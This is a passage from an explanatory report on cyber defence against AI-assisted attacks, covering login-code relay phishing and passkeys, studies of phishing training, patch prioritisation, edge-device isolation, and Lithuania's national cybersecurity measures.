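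The second proof is often a one-time code from a text message or an app. An attacker can get past it by relaying the login:

1. The victim enters a password on a fake page, and the attacker's server immediately passes it to the real site.
2. The real site asks for a code, so the fake page asks the victim for one.
3. The victim types the code, and the server forwards it before it expires.
4. The real site sends the attacker a login token, a piece of data that keeps a user signed in.

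The relay works because a code is just a number, and the real site can't tell which page the victim typed it into.

A passkey fixes this weakness. When a user creates one, the device generates two matching keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on the user's phone, computer or hardware key. At each login, the site sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the address of the page in the browser. A fake page has a different address, so the browser finds no matching passkey. Even if the attacker obtained a signature for the fake address, the real site would reject it. This works however convincing the phishing email is, because the user doesn't have to notice anything suspicious.

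Passkeys have limits. If an account still accepts one-time codes as a fallback, a fake login page can ask for a code instead. Malware can also steal the login token after the user has signed in. Nor do passkeys protect the access keys that programs use to connect to each other, because no person is there to confirm the login. Britain's cyber agency saw attackers exploiting forgotten keys of this kind, among other weaknesses, in autumn 2026.

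Attackers can also steal passwords and tokens by redirecting the victim's connection. NÚKIB (2026) reports that APT28, the Russian military hacking group, falsified the answers that tell a computer where to find services such as Outlook Web Access, then intercepted the traffic. According to the Czech agency, the group compromised devices in the United States, the Czech Republic and other countries. The browser can show the correct address during such an attack, so users have to heed its warning about an invalid security certificate.

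Neither login codes nor passkeys would have stopped the Salesforce thefts. Workers approved the attackers' program on a genuine Salesforce page, so a passkey would only have confirmed that the right person had logged in. A company can prevent such thefts by letting only administrators approve new programs and limiting how much data each program can export. CTAC's analysts similarly recommend checking access rights before any new integration.

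### Does phishing training work?

Many employers train staff with fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They randomly assigned the employees to five groups and used ten different simulated phishing emails over eight months. Employees who clicked saw one of several kinds of training in four of the groups, and only an error page in the fifth. On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the fifth group's.

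| Subject of the test email | Clicked without training | Clicked with training |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. This is a bad sign for defence against AI-assisted attacks, because AI makes it easy to write more tempting messages. In the German university trial, AI tailoring raised the click rate by about five percentage points. That is more than training lowered it in California, although the two workplaces are hard to compare.

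An attacker may also need only one victim. If 20 employees receive an email and each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 95% at untrained employees' click rate and 92% at trained employees' rate.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may already have been more careful. The provider's compulsory annual security course made no measurable difference either. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

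Training prevented some clicks in the trial, but the effect was too small to rely on. UC San Diego's headline about the trial, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, slightly overstates the finding.

An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training could make them more likely to fall for phishing. One possible reason is that some employees mistook the training page for a security system that was protecting them.

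*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) then examined which part of the training has any effect, using three test emails sent to 4,554 employees over six weeks. This time training helped, but a simple warning about the consequences of failing another test worked at least as well. The researchers conclude that people benefit from the reminder rather than the lesson, which few of them read. Rewards for reporting phishing made no difference.

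The design of the training page that employees see after clicking on a test email may matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analyses 17 test-email campaigns among 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. After clicking on one test email and seeing the training page, employees were between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. Pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report a suspicious email largely removed this effect. Most repeat clicking came from lasting differences between people, so some employees need technical protection however often their employer trains them.

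*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable field result. During 2024, the study followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for a test email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of successful attacks halved within six months.

Compulsory training may work better, but this study can't show that because every employee was in the programme, so the researchers compared later months with January instead of with an untrained group. The success rates of their emails also ranged from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix could have produced much of the improvement. Lain and colleagues' 2024 trial found no significant benefit from forcing the most susceptible employees to take training.

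Tailored training also improved participants' quiz scores by 20–25% in a university pilot, according to *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026). But people taking a quiz are prompted to look for phishing, so they may be less likely to spot it during a busy working day.

Two other measures in the 2021 trial worked better than training. Warnings on suspicious emails were effective, and employees' reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. Once one person reports a message, the security team can delete copies from everyone else's inbox.

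AI-tailored phishing could make employee reporting a weaker defence if attackers send fewer, more varied messages. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, employees reported 5.6% of the test emails. At that rate, there is a 94% chance that at least one of 50 recipients reports an email, compared with 5.6% if the attacker writes to only one person.

### Which fixes should come first?

Defenders can't install every fix at once. The developers of Spring, a toolkit for building business software, fixed 91 flaws in a single round of updates in August 2026, according to *Nemzetközi IT biztonsági sajtószemle* (2026), a press review by Hungary's cyber agency, Nemzeti Kibervédelmi Intézet. That brought the year's total to more than 200, compared with 16 in all of 2025.

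Attackers exploited just over 1% of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, so defenders gain a lot by choosing well which flaws to fix first. A severity score describes how much damage a flaw could do, but not how likely attackers are to use it. Defenders can choose better by checking whether attackers can reach the machine from the internet, whether exploit code is public, whether attackers are already using the flaw, and what they could reach from that machine.

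Suppose an organisation has 2,000 fixes to install and can manage 100 a week. If it installs them in random order, the average wait for a fix is about ten weeks. But if 50 of the flaws affect internet-facing machines and have public exploits, the organisation can fix those in half a week by starting with them.

The US government has moved towards this approach. Its cyber agency, CISA, used to have federal agencies work mainly from a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using. In June 2026 it ordered civilian agencies to weigh risks more broadly, according to an automated briefing, Tech Jacks Solutions' *CISA Issues Binding Operational Directive to Change Federal Government's Vulnerability Management Approach* (2026). A flaw enters such a catalogue only after an attack, which is too late for the first victims. The delay matters more when other attackers can copy the exploit within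 hours.

A security newsletter from Tennessee Tech describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the model DeepSeek to run autonomous attacks. The agents searched for internet-facing systems with public exploits, so the newsletter advises patching those systems immediately.

### What isolating edge devices gains

Patching can't protect an edge device from a flaw that its maker hasn't fixed, but isolation can limit what an attacker gains. Administrators usually configure a firewall or VPN gateway through a web page. If only computers on an internal network can open that page, an outsider can't directly exploit a flaw in it.

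The organisation can also restrict where the gateway may connect. Remote staff may need email and a document store, but the gateway does not need to connect to the backups. An intruder who takes over the gateway then has to get past another barrier to reach them, which takes time and may set off an alarm. Sending the gateway's logs to a separate machine preserves evidence even if the intruder erases the originals.

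CTAC's analysts write that many victims lacked such barriers and logs. Many devices are exposed. NÚKIB reported in its review of the second quarter of 2026 that a campaign called Fortibleed hit about 74,000 Fortinet firewalls.

Isolating an edge device still leaves its login page exposed to attackers, because remote staff need to reach that page. An intruder on the device may also be able to capture passwords as people log in. Some organisations could avoid part of this risk by removing devices they no longer need.

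### Does AI favour defenders or attackers?

AI can help defenders find flaws, draft fixes and test them. Developers have an advantage over attackers because they have the source code and can search it before they release a program. Once a user installs a version that fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw on that user's system. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create them, software should gradually become safer.

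The technology leaders who signed the August 2026 open letter wrote that AI is giving defenders "new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). They called the present a "defenders' window", so they expect the advantage to be temporary unless organisations use it.

AI can also help organisations find gaps in their own protection. In August, the US standards agency NIST published a draft guide to using generative AI for this purpose (Miller, 2026, *US NIST urges companies to fight AI risks with AI*).

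Companies can restrict their strongest models to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But the Czech agency NÚKIB concluded in June that misuse of such models was only a matter of time (*Nové AI frontier modely významně navyšují schopnost autonomně detekovat a zneužívat zranitelnosti*, 2026; "New frontier AI models significantly increase the ability to autonomously detect and exploit vulnerabilities").

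The head start is six to seven months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag. If organisations then take 43 days to install a fix, the average Verizon reports, developers have about five months to confirm a flaw, write the fix and release it.

Five months may be enough to fix one flaw but not thousands. By VulnCheck's count, fewer than 1% of the findings from Anthropic's programme had become public records. AI can draft a fix and run a program's tests, but a fix can pass them and still break something they don't cover. So someone who knows the program has to review the fix, and many widely used programs have few people who can.

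The main argument that AI favours attackers is that owners are slow to install fixes, and attackers can use AI to turn a published fix into an exploit. Defenders have to protect every machine, because an attacker needs only one that hasn't been updated. Old equipment may never get a fix because its maker no longer supports it.

VulnCheck's figures on 495 flaws whose exploitation first became known in the first half of 2026 give a rough idea of how often defenders can patch before attackers strike. An organisation that installed each fix on the day the flaw was published could have patched 379 of them (77%) before the first known attack. One that took 31 days could have patched 304 (61%) in time. The true shares are probably lower, because attackers may have started before anyone noticed and some fixes came out after the flaw was published.

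Patching within a month therefore still protects against most of these flaws, even though attacks on some begin within hours. Same-day patching protects against another 15%, including some of the most dangerous cases. For the remaining 23%, attacks began on or before the day the flaw was published, so defenders had to rely on isolation and detection.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more will probably depend on the kind of software. Browsers, phones and cloud services can update with little effort from their users, so finding and fixing flaws faster should favour defenders. Owners of firewalls and hospital equipment may wait weeks to install updates. Fixes to a toolkit such as Spring face an extra delay, because each company that built a program with it has to release its own update before customers can install the fix. For these products, AI favours attackers until owners and suppliers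 patch much faster.

### Lithuania's own measures

Lithuania's largest automatic defence is the NKSC's DNS filter. DNS, the domain name system, translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. When someone follows a link to a site on the NKSC's blocklist, the filter withholds the address and the page doesn't open. The filter works the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the message containing the link.

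The filter blocked about 50,000 requests a day in 2025, or roughly 18 million over the year. It prevented fewer break-ins than that, because an infected computer can request the same blocked address many times. The filter blocked nearly five times as many requests as in 2024, which more users, a longer blocklist or more malicious links could each explain.

Lithuania's defence ministry partly credits the NKSC's preventive measures, including domain blocking, for the 25% fall in recorded incidents. This is plausible, although under-reporting may also have lowered the count. Domain blocking can't stop an attack through a new site that nobody has listed yet. It also doesn't help when attackers use a genuine service, as they did in the Salesforce thefts.

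Other defences block fraudulent messages before they reach the victim or stop the payment when the victim tries to make it. A bank that notices an unusual payment can stop it even if the victim believed the message. In 2025, Lithuania blocked about 13 million fraudulent calls and almost 6 million fake text messages. By the financial industry's count, criminals tried to take €58.8 million, and more than half of it never reached them. Residents still lost about €20.5 million, roughly €0.5 million more than in 2024.

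The weakest part of Lithuania's defence is basic maintenance. The NKSC assessed 153 information systems in 2025 and found 64% vulnerable. On 2 August 2026 it urged organisations to strengthen their protection as AI improved and attacks became more complex, according to LRT's *Augant kibernetinėms grėsmėms, šalies organizacijos raginamos stiprinti sistemų apsaugą* (2026) ("As cyber threats grow, the country's organisations are urged to strengthen system protection").

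In June the NKSC counted 74 public bodies that had not begun to meet the cybersecurity law's requirements or had made too little progress, and the prime minister gave them until 31 August to act. By early October about 40 had still not begun, Lrytas reported. The NKSC said state institutions often had badly configured firewalls, unnecessary open connections and missing updates. It blamed shortages of money, staff and expertise.

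Organisations must meet all the technical requirements by 2027, and the NKSC may inspect and penalise those that don't from 1 January. The deadline could do more against AI-assisted attacks than another warning, because unmet requirements leave the gaps that an automated attacker can find most easily. But the institutions also say they lack specialists, and inspections can't supply them.

Lithuania is also joining a Nordic-Baltic Cybersecurity Consortium with Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence says the members will build a platform to share data on the threats they detect. The NKSC will hire analysts to contribute to it. If Estonia identifies a phishing site, for example, Lithuania could add the site to its filter before the attackers send the link to Lithuanians.

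The project runs from 2026 to 2029 and costs about €14 million, or roughly €500,000 per country per year if the members split the cost equally. Its value will depend on how quickly the data are shared. Attackers with AI agents can rebuild malware soon after a security product detects it, so a list of known malicious files may be out of date within hours. Information about how a group breaks in should stay useful longer, because changing a method takes more work than changing a file.
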